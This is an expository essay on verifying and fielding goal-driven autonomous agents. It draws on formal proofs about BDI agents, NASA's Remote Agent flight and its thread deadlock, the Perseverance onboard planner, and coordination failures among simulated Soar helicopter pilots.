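Changing an agent may also mean changing the property to be proved. Webster and colleagues improved their aircraft so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft seemed to be turning left, as a sensible pilot would. This made the old property, always turn right, false, so they replaced it with separate properties for each apparent intention of the other pilot. The checker confirmed these, but whether the new behaviour is safer depends on how well the aircraft can read another pilot's intentions. Even copying out a property can introduce mistakes. As printed in their paper, the taxiing rule requires an agent that believes it is taxiing *not* to believe it has clearance.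 This is almost certainly a misprint, because the same rule appears correctly for the simpler models, but a checker given that formula would have tested for the opposite of the rule.

Winikoff's other main doubt concerned hidden assumptions, and a simulated waste-disposal robot illustrates it. The robot explores a grid, picks up rubbish and carries it to bins. To prove that it finishes, Winikoff defined a number M as the total rubbish the robot believes is on the squares, plus half of whatever it is carrying. A square the robot has not looked at counts as one more than the largest possible amount, so looking at it lowers M. Picking up four units lowers M by two, because carried rubbish counts half, and dropping them in a bin lowers it by another two. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, so M must reach zero. At that point the robot is carrying nothing and believes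 that every square is clean.

The robot failed in tests when its beliefs were wrong. If it believed that a dirty square was clean, it never went there and finished with rubbish still on the ground. If it believed that a clean square was dirty, it tried to pick up rubbish that wasn't there, M stayed the same, and it tried again forever. The proof had assumed, without stating it, that the robot's beliefs were true and that there was at least one bin.

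Winikoff then ran the robot from all 35.8 million starting positions within chosen limits on a grid of four squares, which took just under 44 minutes. A thousand random starts took less than half a second and revealed the same four kinds of behaviour caused by false beliefs. Even a quick test can therefore be a useful check on a proof's assumptions, though this doesn't show that testing is better than proof. The tests succeeded because Winikoff had thought of giving the robot false beliefs, and a proof that allowed for them would have failed at the same place.

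Verification may also address only a small part of the problem. Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of roughly 1,100 accidental computer-related deaths up to 1992. Software errors caused no more than 3% of them, while over 90% involved faulty interaction between people and computers. These figures are old and come from conventional systems, so they can't be applied directly to autonomous agents, which fewer people interact with from moment to moment. But the figures are still a reason to include operators in the analysis.

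### Replies to the doubts

Dennis and colleagues' method partly addresses the worry about hidden assumptions. Because their checker lets any listed report arrive at any time, a proof that needs accurate sensors fails until someone states that assumption. Webster and colleagues also built a more explicit model of the airspace, with distances and times, and proved that in that model the aircraft always stays at least 500 feet from an intruder. They proposed using flight simulation to check the model's accuracy.

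Winikoff proposed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A formal proof would support some of its claims, and tests, hazard analysis and studies of the operators would support others. For the waste robot, the top claim would be that the ground is clean, not that the robot believes it is. Anyone defending that claim would have to explain why the robot's beliefs about the ground should be correct, and so would notice the assumption the proof had left out. Winikoff also suggested comparing tests with proofs in small steps, so that any disagreement between them points to a particular cause.

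An agent may be able to monitor some assumptions that can't be confirmed before it starts work. Winikoff cites a proposal by John Rushby to combine proof before deployment with such monitoring afterwards. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, applies the idea to certification, with a system that detects when it is leaving the conditions for which it was certified. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an agent that uses verification to make decisions. Before the agent starts, a program translates it into a probabilistic model, which the agent then queries to compare the likely consequences of its options. Monitoring can catch a broken assumption only if the designers thought to monitor it, so it would not help the cycling agent if nobody had thought of ice.

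### Learned perception and learned decisions

Many newer agents combine programmed and learned parts. Agiollo and Omicini's 2025 survey describes designs in which trained models handle perception, which is hard to write as symbolic rules. The effect on a proof depends on which part of the agent is learned. If a neural network processes the aircraft's camera images and supplies the belief that there is an intruder, the collision property still holds, because the checker already allowed that belief to appear at any time. But it becomes harder to defend the assumption that the belief is true, since that now depends on how the network performs on images it was not tested on.

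Learned decisions are a greater problem. Agiollo and Omicini also discuss "generative" BDI designs, in which generative AI helps manage the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. If a model can add a plan while the agent is running, the earlier proof no longer covers the program in control. Dennis and colleagues foresaw this difficulty with agents that learn plans, and suggested that an agent might check each new plan against its safety constraints before using it. Judging by their running times, this would be difficult for an aircraft with seconds to decide.

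Researchers can also prove things about neural networks, but usually about their inputs and outputs. A typical proof shows that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter the network's answer, or that a network with a few numerical inputs never gives a certain output while those inputs stay within stated ranges. Such results can be closer to outcomes than a proof about beliefs, because they apply directly to what the sensors measure. But a trained network has no labelled entry for "intruder" or "avoid" that a checker could look up, so the collision property cannot be stated in the same form. Proving instead that the network orders a turn whenever the image shows an approaching aircraft would require an exact definition of which images show one. An agent with learned perception and programmed decisions has the same difficulty when it turns an image into a belief, although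 researchers can still prove things about the choices it makes from that belief.

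## Spacecraft given goals instead of commands

NASA has put agents with explicit goals in control of spacecraft that nobody could reach to repair. The best documented is Remote Agent, a program that flew the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week in May 1999. Its developers counted the faults they found on the ground and published what went wrong in flight. Another NASA group then used a model checker to search the code for the worst of the errors. Unlike experiments in Tileworld and proofs about an agent's beliefs, these accounts show which parts of such an agent failed in practice.

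Controllers normally operate a probe by sending it a long list of timed commands, but they could instead send goals to Remote Agent, a program that worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of telling a probe to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and to run its engine 90% of the time. The goal list for the flight was very short: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

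### Planner, executive and diagnosis engine

Remote Agent combined three programs, each with a domain model, which is a programmed description of the spacecraft. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The probe had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner added a turn to point the camera at each one. In the planner's model, the engine could run only while the probe pointed in a constant direction, had to be in standby immediately before and after, and needed 2,416 watts. The planner made its choices one at a time, and if it reached a dead end, it went back to an earlier choice and tried another option. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

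The executive broke each task down into commands and sent them. It treated each goal as a state to maintain for a certain time, which made the goals declarative. If a device had to stay on until noon but turned off at eleven, the executive would try to turn it on again.

The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, predicted what the sensors should read after each command. When a reading differed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that would explain it. If a sensor showed no current, for instance, the switch might have stuck or the sensor might have failed. Livingstone then suggested the least demanding repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the probe in a standby state and called the planner to make a new plan that allowed for the fault.

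Several tasks ran at once, and one might need the camera on while another needed it off. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains how the executive prevented such conflicts. Before a task tried to bring about a property, such as "camera on", it had to lock that property in a shared table, which stopped other tasks from pursuing the opposite. The program also kept a database of what was currently true on board. A daemon, a background process that sleeps until something changes, compared the table with the database. If "camera on" was locked in the table but the database showed the camera off, the daemon tried to restore the property or interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

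Repairs could create further conflicts. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that pointed the engine and the one that pointed the solar panels shared an electronics board. Resetting the board could restore contact with the engine mechanism but also interrupted control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues conclude that the recovery system had to account for the whole schedule when it chose a repair, not only the failed task.

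### The flight of May 1999

The team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. Two months before the flight, the mission's managers limited engine use to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid in July. Because of concerns about temperature, they also asked that Remote Agent leave the camera on between uses. The team replaced the six-day trial with a two-day one, then skipped the 12-hour trial when an unrelated fault on the probe used up much of the available time.

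The run began on Monday 17 May at 11:04 a.m., California time. The controllers soon saw the planner backtracking much more than it had the day before, in a ground rehearsal with supposedly identical inputs. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that a file of asteroid targets had different contents on the probe and on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. But the team had also failed to predict the planner's search, even though they had run an identical planner on the ground the day before, because they had given that one different goals.

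Remote Agent then dealt with a camera switch that appeared to have stuck on, a fault the team had simulated by feeding it false readings. It made a new plan that left the camera running, then turned the probe towards asteroids, took photographs and started the engine. Around seven on Tuesday morning, the controllers realised that it had not switched the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped working through the plan. The controllers sent low-level commands to collect more information, then ended the run with about 70% of the objectives met.

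By late that afternoon the team had traced the fault to a timing error between two parts of the executive. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, credits Remote Agent itself with providing all the clues. Bernard and colleagues describe a more ordinary investigation using detailed telemetry. The telemetry showed that the program was still running and had not abandoned its plan, and that the problem was more than one unsent command. This traceability was useful because it narrowed the search within hours. But the cause was neither a goal nor a belief, so nobody could have found it in the agent's stated reasons for acting.

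The team wrote a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it, because the team had not tested it enough and the error seemed very unlikely to recur in a short run. They did accept a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight. On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent diagnosed three more simulated faults, in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster.

During this run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the ordinary flight software and Remote Agent. Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was therefore wrong, and it stopped sending the commands to start the engine. Nayak and colleagues consider this the correct response to the information it had. The team had known that a lost message could cause this kind of error. Repeating the readings at intervals would have prevented it, but they had judged this beyond the scope of an experiment.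 The error did no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives.

Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives, but each required only one successful demonstration of a capability, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure. It handled every fault that the team simulated but could not correct either of the two that arose on their own. Both were software faults, whereas its diagnostic model described the spacecraft's hardware.

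### A deadlock that testing missed

The fault that stopped the executive involved two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time and take turns on the processor. Call them A and B. Each slept until the other signalled that it had something to do. Every signal also raised a counter, so that a thread could tell whether a signal had arrived while it was busy. Thread A repeated three steps: compare the counter with the value it last saw and sleep if there was no change; record the new value; signal B. The deadlock arose as follows:

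1. A compares the counter with its recorded value, finds no change and is about to go to sleep.
2. The processor switches to B before A is asleep.
3. B signals A. The counter goes up, but the signal wakes nobody, because A is not yet asleep.
4. B goes to sleep until A signals.
5. The processor returns to A, which has already made its comparison and goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.

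Threads A and B could now each be woken only by the other. The remedy is to put A's comparison and its decision to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to the other thread. B then cannot signal between the two steps.

The error occurred only if the processor switched between threads at a particular moment. According to Havelund and colleagues, it had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing, even though the threads had gone through the same exchange thousands of times on the ground. More testing of the same kind would have been a poor way to find it because testers couldn't control when the processor switched, whereas a model checker can try every possible moment.

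Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in a neighbouring part of the executive two years earlier. In April and May 1997 they applied the model checker SPIN to the code that managed the lock table. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. They then checked whether every task released all its locks before it ended, and whether every task that relied on a locked property eventually stopped if that property failed. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it about one week. The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than 20 seconds.

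The study found five errors. Three broke the requirement about stopping tasks, one broke the requirement about releasing locks, and one only made the program do some work twice. In one error, a property could fail just as the daemon was going to sleep after finding no conflict between the lock table and the database. The daemon then slept through the failure, and the tasks that relied on the property carried on. Another error left a lock in place after its task had ended, because the programmers had protected the rest of the code against interruption but not the step that released the lock. These faults were in the mechanism for preventing goal conflicts, so nobody could have found them by reading the goals it was protecting.

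The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors. But Havelund and colleagues were evaluating the method rather than certifying the program. The code that failed in flight was written after the study ended, and nobody repeated the analysis on it.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team challenged the group to see how quickly formal methods could find the cause. Some members read the executive's code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning their checker had found the deadlock. This is weaker evidence than the 1997 study, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised a pattern they had seen before. It does show that a suspicion can be checked quickly, since extracting the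 small model took about two hours.

### What the developers could foresee

Bernard and colleagues analysed the 580 problem reports that developers and testers filed in the two years before the flight.

| Part of the system | Problem reports |
|---|---|
| Planner | 233 |
| Executive | 100 |
| Diagnosis engine | 85 |
| System as a whole | 77 |
| Simulator | 30 |
| Manager linking Remote Agent to the flight software | 22 |
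| Communication | 22 |
| Other | 11 |

Nayak and colleagues mention more than 800 bugs in six months of testing. They note that developers often fixed bugs without filing a formal report, which may explain the difference. About 45% of the bug reports on the planner concerned its domain model, and fewer than 10% its general reasoning engine.

The most troublesome planner faults appeared in the last four months, after the formal tests had ended. In most of them the planner worked correctly but ran out of time because its search kept returning to the same dead ends. The tests were based on turns of at most 20 minutes, but the probe took over an hour to make some turns. The shorter scenario made this worse by removing the idle time between tasks that had let the planner avoid backtracking. One fault depended on a combination of three durations: the engine's start-up time, the time left until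 the next photographs, and the time needed to turn the probe to the first asteroid. The automatic test generator had covered every pair of values, but not every combination of three.

The team could not test every situation in which the planner might have to replan, since the two-day run had 172,800 possible times for it, one for each second. The developers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests for times at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days, so the team prepared a procedure for that case. They could predict the planner this well only after they had fixed the scenario and redesigned it to avoid combinations known to cause trouble.

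Testing the program on realistic equipment was slow. The team ran more than 300 tests on its cheapest flight-like computers, using its own simulators, but only ten on one of the realistic test stands and two on the other. As the flight approached, correcting a bug became riskier than leaving it alone, because each correction required another round of tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team often kept the faulty code and restricted the scenario so that the program would not reach it.

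Bernard and colleagues write of Remote Agent (RA) that "methods do not yet exist to characterize RA's expected behavior in novel situations". They could not state precisely where the program would stop behaving correctly. Readable models helped them check individual rules, but problems arose when rules interacted unexpectedly, and some of those rules rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Elsewhere in the report, they say that Remote Agent's behaviour could be predicted within an envelope, like that of conventional fault protection. The two statements are compatible if the envelope covers only situations close to those already tested.

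The team also argued that confidence in the parts could justify confidence in the whole. The tests had not included the exact set of asteroids the planner received in flight, but they had covered how it planned each individual photograph. This argument is reasonable for nearly independent photographs. It is much less convincing for a crowded schedule, where durations that are harmless alone can cause a failure in combination, as the fault with the three durations shows.

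The main failures can be sorted by the part of the design in which they arose.

| Source | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The asteroid file on the probe differed from the copy on the ground | Unexpected search, correct plan |
| Domain model, together with the search | Long turns and a crowded schedule produced too many dead ends | No plan in time during some ground tests |
| Engine | The processor could switch threads between a check and a sleep | Deadlock; the run ended early |
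| Interface | A message about the ion engine disappeared | False belief, harmless on this occasion |

In each of these cases, Remote Agent pursued only the goals in its list. Someone who read that list would have known what the program was trying to do, but could have predicted only the first failure, and only by comparing the two copies of the file.

### An experiment that became routine

A later agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, operated for years on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how it recognised events of scientific interest, redirected the satellite to observe them and sent only the most valuable data to the ground. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) reports that its planner, CASPER, was developed from a ground-based planning system. A separate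 program carried out the plans.

The software began operating on board in January 2004, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006) report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that it had become the satellite's primary operations system by November 2004. It was also an early mixture of programmed and learned parts, since some of its event detectors were trained on examples.

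The agent's promotion from experiment to routine use is good evidence that the operators trusted it, but does not measure how often it made mistakes. Anomalies occurred, and Tran and colleagues describe how the software and its safeguards handled them.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

The largest recent record comes from Perseverance, a rover that landed on Mars in February 2021. Earlier Mars rovers worked from a fixed timetable, and so did Perseverance at first. Operators had to allow generous time and energy for each activity, because they couldn't know how cold the motors would be or how long a drive would take. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that activities on the Curiosity rover used 28% less than their allowance on average. The rover often sat idle for the remaining time.

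On 5 October 2023, JPL switched to an onboard planner that adjusts the timetable itself. Its goals are less abstract than Remote Agent's. Operators list activities, such as a drive or a set of images, and write the commands for each one. They also give each activity a priority, a permitted time and other conditions. The planner decides when the activities run, when the rover sleeps and when to heat its motors and instruments. It can also leave out an activity that doesn't fit.

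The planner never backtracks. It takes the activity with the highest priority, schedules it at a time that satisfies all the conditions, and moves on to the next. This can produce a worse schedule than a full search. If a drive takes the only warm hour of the day, a less important activity that needed that hour drops out, even if the drive could have started later. But the planner avoids the kind of search that ran out of time on Deep Space 1. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an analysis proving that each stage of the calculation must end. The developers replaced one routine with a table so they could guarantee this.

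Small differences in the operators' instructions can still change what the rover does. In one test, Parjan and Gaines gave the planner four activities in a chain, A to D. B overran, leaving no time for C. If D's condition was that C had finished, the planner dropped D as well. If the condition was that C had finished *or had not been scheduled*, D went ahead. Operators could use either condition to make D follow C, and the rover would behave the same way until something went wrong.

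The planner revises the schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and also when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. Chien calls the resulting "highly variable outcomes" a challenge for testing, because changes in temperature, energy or duration can lead to a different schedule. The first test campaign checked 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies. The team resolved some by changing the software and others by giving operators a new rule. Heating caused several of the critical anomalies, because the time needed to warm a motor depends on the time of day, on other activities that use the same heater and on whether the rover has been asleep.

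*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how JPL then introduced the planner gradually. The planner first controlled the rover for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved nothing, and later for a full Martian day, or sol. The first version for regular use could shift activities in time but had to keep their order. The next could also reorder them and add optional activities when time and energy were left over.

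Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols. It had executed over 12,000 activities and revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Waldram reports that 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports after October 2023 concerned the new system, including the changes it brought on the ground. None forced the mission to return to fixed timetables.

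Six of the 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram's list of causes also totals six, with three and a half for flaws in how the plans described heating, one and a half for the planner's own software, and one for a ground procedure. The fractions reflect shared causes. The rover had executed 7,810 activities by January 2025, so failures serious enough for a report seem to have been rare. As on Deep Space 1, the description of the spacecraft caused more trouble than the reasoning engine, although six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

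The planner's model cannot represent some facts about the rover. Switching one heater on or off puts a mechanical load on the arm that handles rock samples, which can disturb its force sensor and damage the hardware. Operators therefore have to keep the rover awake through several activities when the planner would otherwise let it sleep to save energy.

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities succeeded. This was only partly due to the planner. The models that operators use on the ground overestimate how much energy the rover will need, so there is usually some to spare. One optional activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. The scientists were pleased, but they had not known when it would run.

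### Narrow scope and independent protection

The builders of each of these agents limited what it could do and added other safeguards. Remote Agent controlled only some of the probe's systems. Its planner could choose only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and for the flight the team further restricted it to the directions needed for communicating with Earth, thrusting and photographing asteroids. If Livingstone detected certain faults outside its remit, it could only send the controllers a request to end the experiment.

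A single command, from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault-protection software, could disable Remote Agent completely. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than those of the ordinary software, so that it would react to a fault first. If it did not solve the problem quickly enough, the ordinary software would shut it down and take over. Remote Agent could still harm the probe, mainly by sending bad commands or by using too much memory, processing time or radio capacity. The team tested the effects of overuse by running a program that deliberately used up those resources. To guard against bad commands, engineers reviewed what Remote Agent had sent in the main test runs, and software checked the commands against the mission's rules.

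These safeguards made the deadlock much less serious than it might have been, but they did not prevent it, and people on the ground noticed that the engine was still running. On Earth Observing-1, Tran and colleagues likewise built the agent in layers, with redundant safeguards to protect the satellite from the agent's mistakes. On Perseverance, the commands inside a drive can stop it if the battery runs low, whatever the planner has scheduled, and the rover also has its own fault protection.

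The good safety record of these missions is therefore evidence about the whole arrangement, including its limits and safeguards, not just its explicit goals. The builders also gave up flexibility to achieve that record. Perseverance's planner has several abilities that JPL has never switched on, such as extending an activity when time allows or aiming for a preferred start time. Waldram explains that these abilities were not useful enough to justify testing them and preparing operators to use them.

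## Simulated military pilots built on goal hierarchies

Remote Agent and Perseverance's planner each controlled a single vehicle, and their builders could narrow its task until few surprises remained. A simulated battlefield is harder to control because it contains unscripted opponents and teammates who may crash, misread a sensor or miss a message. In the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted to fill such battlefields with thousands of aircraft, vehicles and soldiers for training. Its existing programs could fly in formation along a route but needed human operators to guide them from one task to the next. Researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University therefore built pilots in Soar that could carry out whole missions, first for fighters and later for helicopters.

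### TacAir-Soar

TacAir-Soar, the program for fixed-wing aircraft, represented a pilot's goals as operators and used rules to break them down into smaller operators. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) gives an example with five levels. A pilot on patrol decides to intercept an enemy, chooses a defensive attack, tries to get close enough to fire, and so turns to a particular heading. The program had over 450 such subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten levels deep. Each simulated pilot perceived only what a real aircraft's sensors would show.

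A pilot often has more than one goal, such as intercepting one aircraft while evading a missile from another. Soar allows only one operator at a time in each state, so the pilot can't run two goal hierarchies in parallel. A programmer can have the evasion replace the intercept until the danger has passed, or can make the evasion a step within the intercept, so that the intercept stays active while the aircraft turns away. The second arrangement makes the trace of the pilot's decisions slightly misleading, because evading one aircraft's missile appears as part of intercepting another aircraft. Sometimes one manoeuvre serves both goals. After firing a radar-guided missile, a fighter pilot may turn partly aside, which keeps the target on the radar and slows the approach to it.

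### The exercises of 1997 and 1998

TacAir-Soar's largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour operational training exercise. The program's developers, Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), report in *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* that it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. It flew 722 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), more than 95% of them successfully. This is good evidence that a hierarchy of explicit goals could guide simulated pilots through hundreds of varied missions, although the success rate does not measure how sensibly they behaved during those missions.

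RoadRunner 98, a smaller exercise in July 1998, trained American aircrews for five days, with TacAir-Soar flying extra aircraft alongside them. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, reports more than 200 sorties. The program's main missions were to attack air defences and bomb enemy airfields, with other aircraft as escorts. When the escorts failed to hold off the enemy, the TacAir-Soar pilots abandoned their missions to defend themselves. If the pilots assigned to attack the air defences did this, ground fire would probably destroy the bombers that followed.

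On the first two days, the program's pilots shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues regard this as a good sign of the program's flexibility but bad for the exercise, because the pilots were too busy chasing enemy aircraft to do their main job. By the third day the trainees had caught up, and by the end of the week they protected the package so well that the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets. The program's priorities were enough to predict that a pilot under attack would fight, but predicting whether it would bomb the airfield also required knowing how well the trainees would fly.

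In a demonstration called COYOTE 98, a human pilot was leading a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice but had not mastered the vocabulary, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the leader told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the message, asked for an authentication code and flew straight on. Air force procedure required pilots to verify unknown instructions this way, and the programmers had deliberately included that rule.

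The developers had hyperlinked such rules to the doctrine and interviews they were based on, and observers could inspect a pilot's decisions during a run. But the military experts who reviewed the behaviour wanted a better view of what went into each decision, so the developers added a display that showed the pilot's picture of the situation and the decision it had reached. Nielsen worked for the company that was transferring TacAir-Soar to the armed forces, so favourable judgements in this account need some caution, but his position makes the story of the neglected missions more credible.

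### Subgoals that outlive their reasons

The pilot's picture of the situation can go out of date in the middle of a task. Wray and Laird describe how this leads a pilot to carry on with a subgoal after the reason for it has gone:

1. Enemy aircraft enter the patrol area, and the lead pilot decides to intercept them. Its orders allow deadly force.
2. The tactic depends on numbers. The pilot should attack offensively if its side has at least as many aircraft as the enemy, and defensively if it has fewer. It begins a counting subtask and finds, say, two friendly aircraft and three enemy ones.
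3. It chooses a defensive attack and starts on the steps of that plan.
4. One enemy aircraft flees. The sides are now equal, so the pilot should switch to an offensive attack, but its stored count is still three and it continues as before.

Soar automatically withdraws a simple conclusion when the facts behind it change. But to count aircraft, the pilot has to remember which ones it has already included and leave out non-combatants. The program therefore stores the count as an assumption, which remains in memory until something removes it. Meanwhile, other friendly pilots may be acting on the expectation that their leader has gone on the offensive.

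Programmers can write rules that delete the count whenever an aircraft leaves. But a change at any level of the hierarchy may undermine an assumption at any lower level, and programmers would have to foresee every such combination. Wray and Laird concluded from TacAir-Soar and other large programs that this took a great deal of work and still left gaps. The resulting agents failed in "difficult-to-understand, difficult-to-duplicate ways". Such failures are hard to diagnose even with a trace, which would show a pilot that believed it was outnumbered and acted accordingly. An investigator would still have to discover that the belief was out of date.

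Wray and Laird wanted the architecture to prevent the problem for every task, so that programmers would not have to solve it for each one. The first method they describe kept a list of the higher-level facts that each assumption depended on, and withdrew the assumption when one of those facts changed. The Soar group tried this on a program that flew a simulated aircraft, but gave it up. The modified program took at least twice as long to run as the original, and the lists used up memory because they kept growing during manoeuvres that lasted for minutes.

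The second method keeps a list of the higher-level facts that each subgoal depends on. Soar's developers call this list a goal dependency set. Soar and PRS already recorded the facts that led to a subgoal when it began, but they did not update the record as the agent reasoned further. With the new method, each time the agent stores an assumption within a subgoal, the program works out which higher-level facts the assumption depends on and adds them to the list. If any fact on the list changes, the program removes the subgoal and everything stored in it. When the enemy aircraft flees, the program removes the count and the pilot starts counting again.

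This remedy is cruder, because the pilot may also lose sound conclusions and have to work them out again, but it takes much less computation. If a subgoal contains *n* beliefs, the first method may take a number of steps proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *n*, because it goes back over earlier beliefs for each new one. The second inspects each belief only once. With 100 beliefs, the first method may therefore take 5,050 steps, while the second takes 100. Wray and Laird's analysis and experiments both supported the second method as an efficient solution.

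The change lets an observer reliably make one general prediction, that a subgoal will end when the recorded higher-level facts it depends on change. Those recorded facts can still be wrong. If the enemy leaves but the radar never shows it, nothing on the list changes and the defensive attack continues. Programmers also still have to handle contradictory assumptions within a single subgoal.

### Nine breakdowns in helicopter companies

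The simulated helicopter pilots first used the model that had worked for fighter pilots. Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom (2000), in *Flexible Group Behavior*, recall that this soon led to highly visible failures, because helicopter missions require far more coordination. In a typical attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts inspect the battle position. When the scouts report, the others move up, hide behind hills and rise briefly to fire.

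Each pilot ran its own copy of Soar with its own hierarchy of operators, and the programmers added special plans for coordination. One plan required a scout to notify the waiting helicopters once it had finished. These plans were adequate for two or three pilots in carefully controlled scenarios. Coordination began to fail as the companies grew and the human pilots advising the project asked for more complex missions. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists nine examples of these failures from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996.

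In the best-known case, a company reached the holding point and its only scout flew forward and crashed into a hillside. The other pilots waited indefinitely for the scout's message, which would have ended the wait and started the next stage. Each pilot was doing exactly what its current operator required, but none had an instruction for what to do if the message never arrived.

In another breakdown, the roles were reversed, and every helicopter except a scout crashed or was shot down on the way to the holding point. The scout still inspected the battle position correctly, although the task no longer had a purpose, and then waited for the lost company to move forward.

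A third involved the company's commander, whose engagement with the enemy ended abnormally. The commander flew home and left its company at the battle position. Returning to base is the natural next step for a pilot whose attack is over, and because the hierarchy described the attack as the commander's own activity, ending it did not require the commander to tell anyone else.

In a fourth case, a company met an enemy vehicle on its route and began to avoid it. One pilot unexpectedly destroyed the vehicle with its gun but did not tell the others, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. The pilot had done more than its goal of protecting itself required, and the others' plan was sensible given what they believed.

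The remaining five left similar gaps in what the programmers had written.

| What happened | What the instructions lacked |
|---|---|
| One pilot processed its orders early and flew to the battle position, leaving the others at base | A condition that the whole company be ready to leave |
| The orders assigned nobody to scout, and the company waited forever at the holding point | A check that someone held the role |
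| The commander sent instructions while some pilots were busy, and those pilots never took them in | Confirmation that everyone had received them |
| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over | A condition under which the company's mission becomes impossible |
| Two companies accidentally shared radio channels, one commander's first message did not get through, and that company hung | A response to prolonged silence |

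Some of these failures began with a crash, a faulty order or a lost message. The mishap led to a failed mission because the agents kept pursuing goals that made sense only if everyone else was doing their part. Cohen and Levesque's rule for individual agents would have let the waiting pilots drop their goal once they believed it was impossible, but nothing led them to believe that.

### STEAM and joint intentions

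At first, Tambe's group added a coordination plan for each failure. This was slow because they had to see a failure in a run before they could write a plan to prevent it. New failures kept appearing as the scenarios grew, and plans written for attack helicopters were of little use for anything else.

Tambe then tried giving the pilots a general theory of teamwork. The theory, also developed by Cohen and Levesque, extends their persistent goal to a group. A team Θ has a joint persistent goal, written JPG(Θ, p, q), when its members are jointly committed to achieving p for a reason q. They may abandon p only when they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that it is irrelevant because q no longer holds. Mutual belief means that every member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member who privately discovers that the goal is finished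 or hopeless must therefore make sure the others find out before leaving. A joint intention is a joint commitment to a team action, held while the members mutually believe that they are carrying it out.

Tambe's program, STEAM, adds this to Soar in four ways:

- It marks some operators as belonging to the team. "Engage the enemy" is a team operator, while hiding behind a hill remains an individual one.
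- Members agree before they start a team operator and again before they end it.
- The program monitors who holds each role. If a member can't perform a role, the team may give it to someone else.
- A pilot weighs the cost of sending a message against the harm that silence might do, since radio traffic takes time and can reveal a helicopter's position.

With these rules, a company that knew its scout had crashed would treat scouting as an unfilled role and could send another helicopter. If it had none to send, it would agree that the task was impossible and stop waiting. The commander could not fly home alone, because ending the engagement would require telling the company. The pilot that shot the enemy vehicle would have a reason to tell the team, since its goal of avoiding the vehicle had become irrelevant.

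STEAM was small compared with the problem it addressed. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) counts 251 general rules, and Tambe's fuller account gives about 300. None of the rules mentions helicopters. Tambe used them for three kinds of team: attack companies of up to eight, groups of up to sixteen escort and transport helicopters, and a team of simulated soccer players. This reuse is good evidence that the rules captured something more general than a list of past mistakes.

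### Whether the goals failed or were missing

One could read the nine breakdowns as a failure of explicit goals, because the programmers had written readable goals with advice from experienced pilots and could still discover the bad outcomes only by watching them happen.

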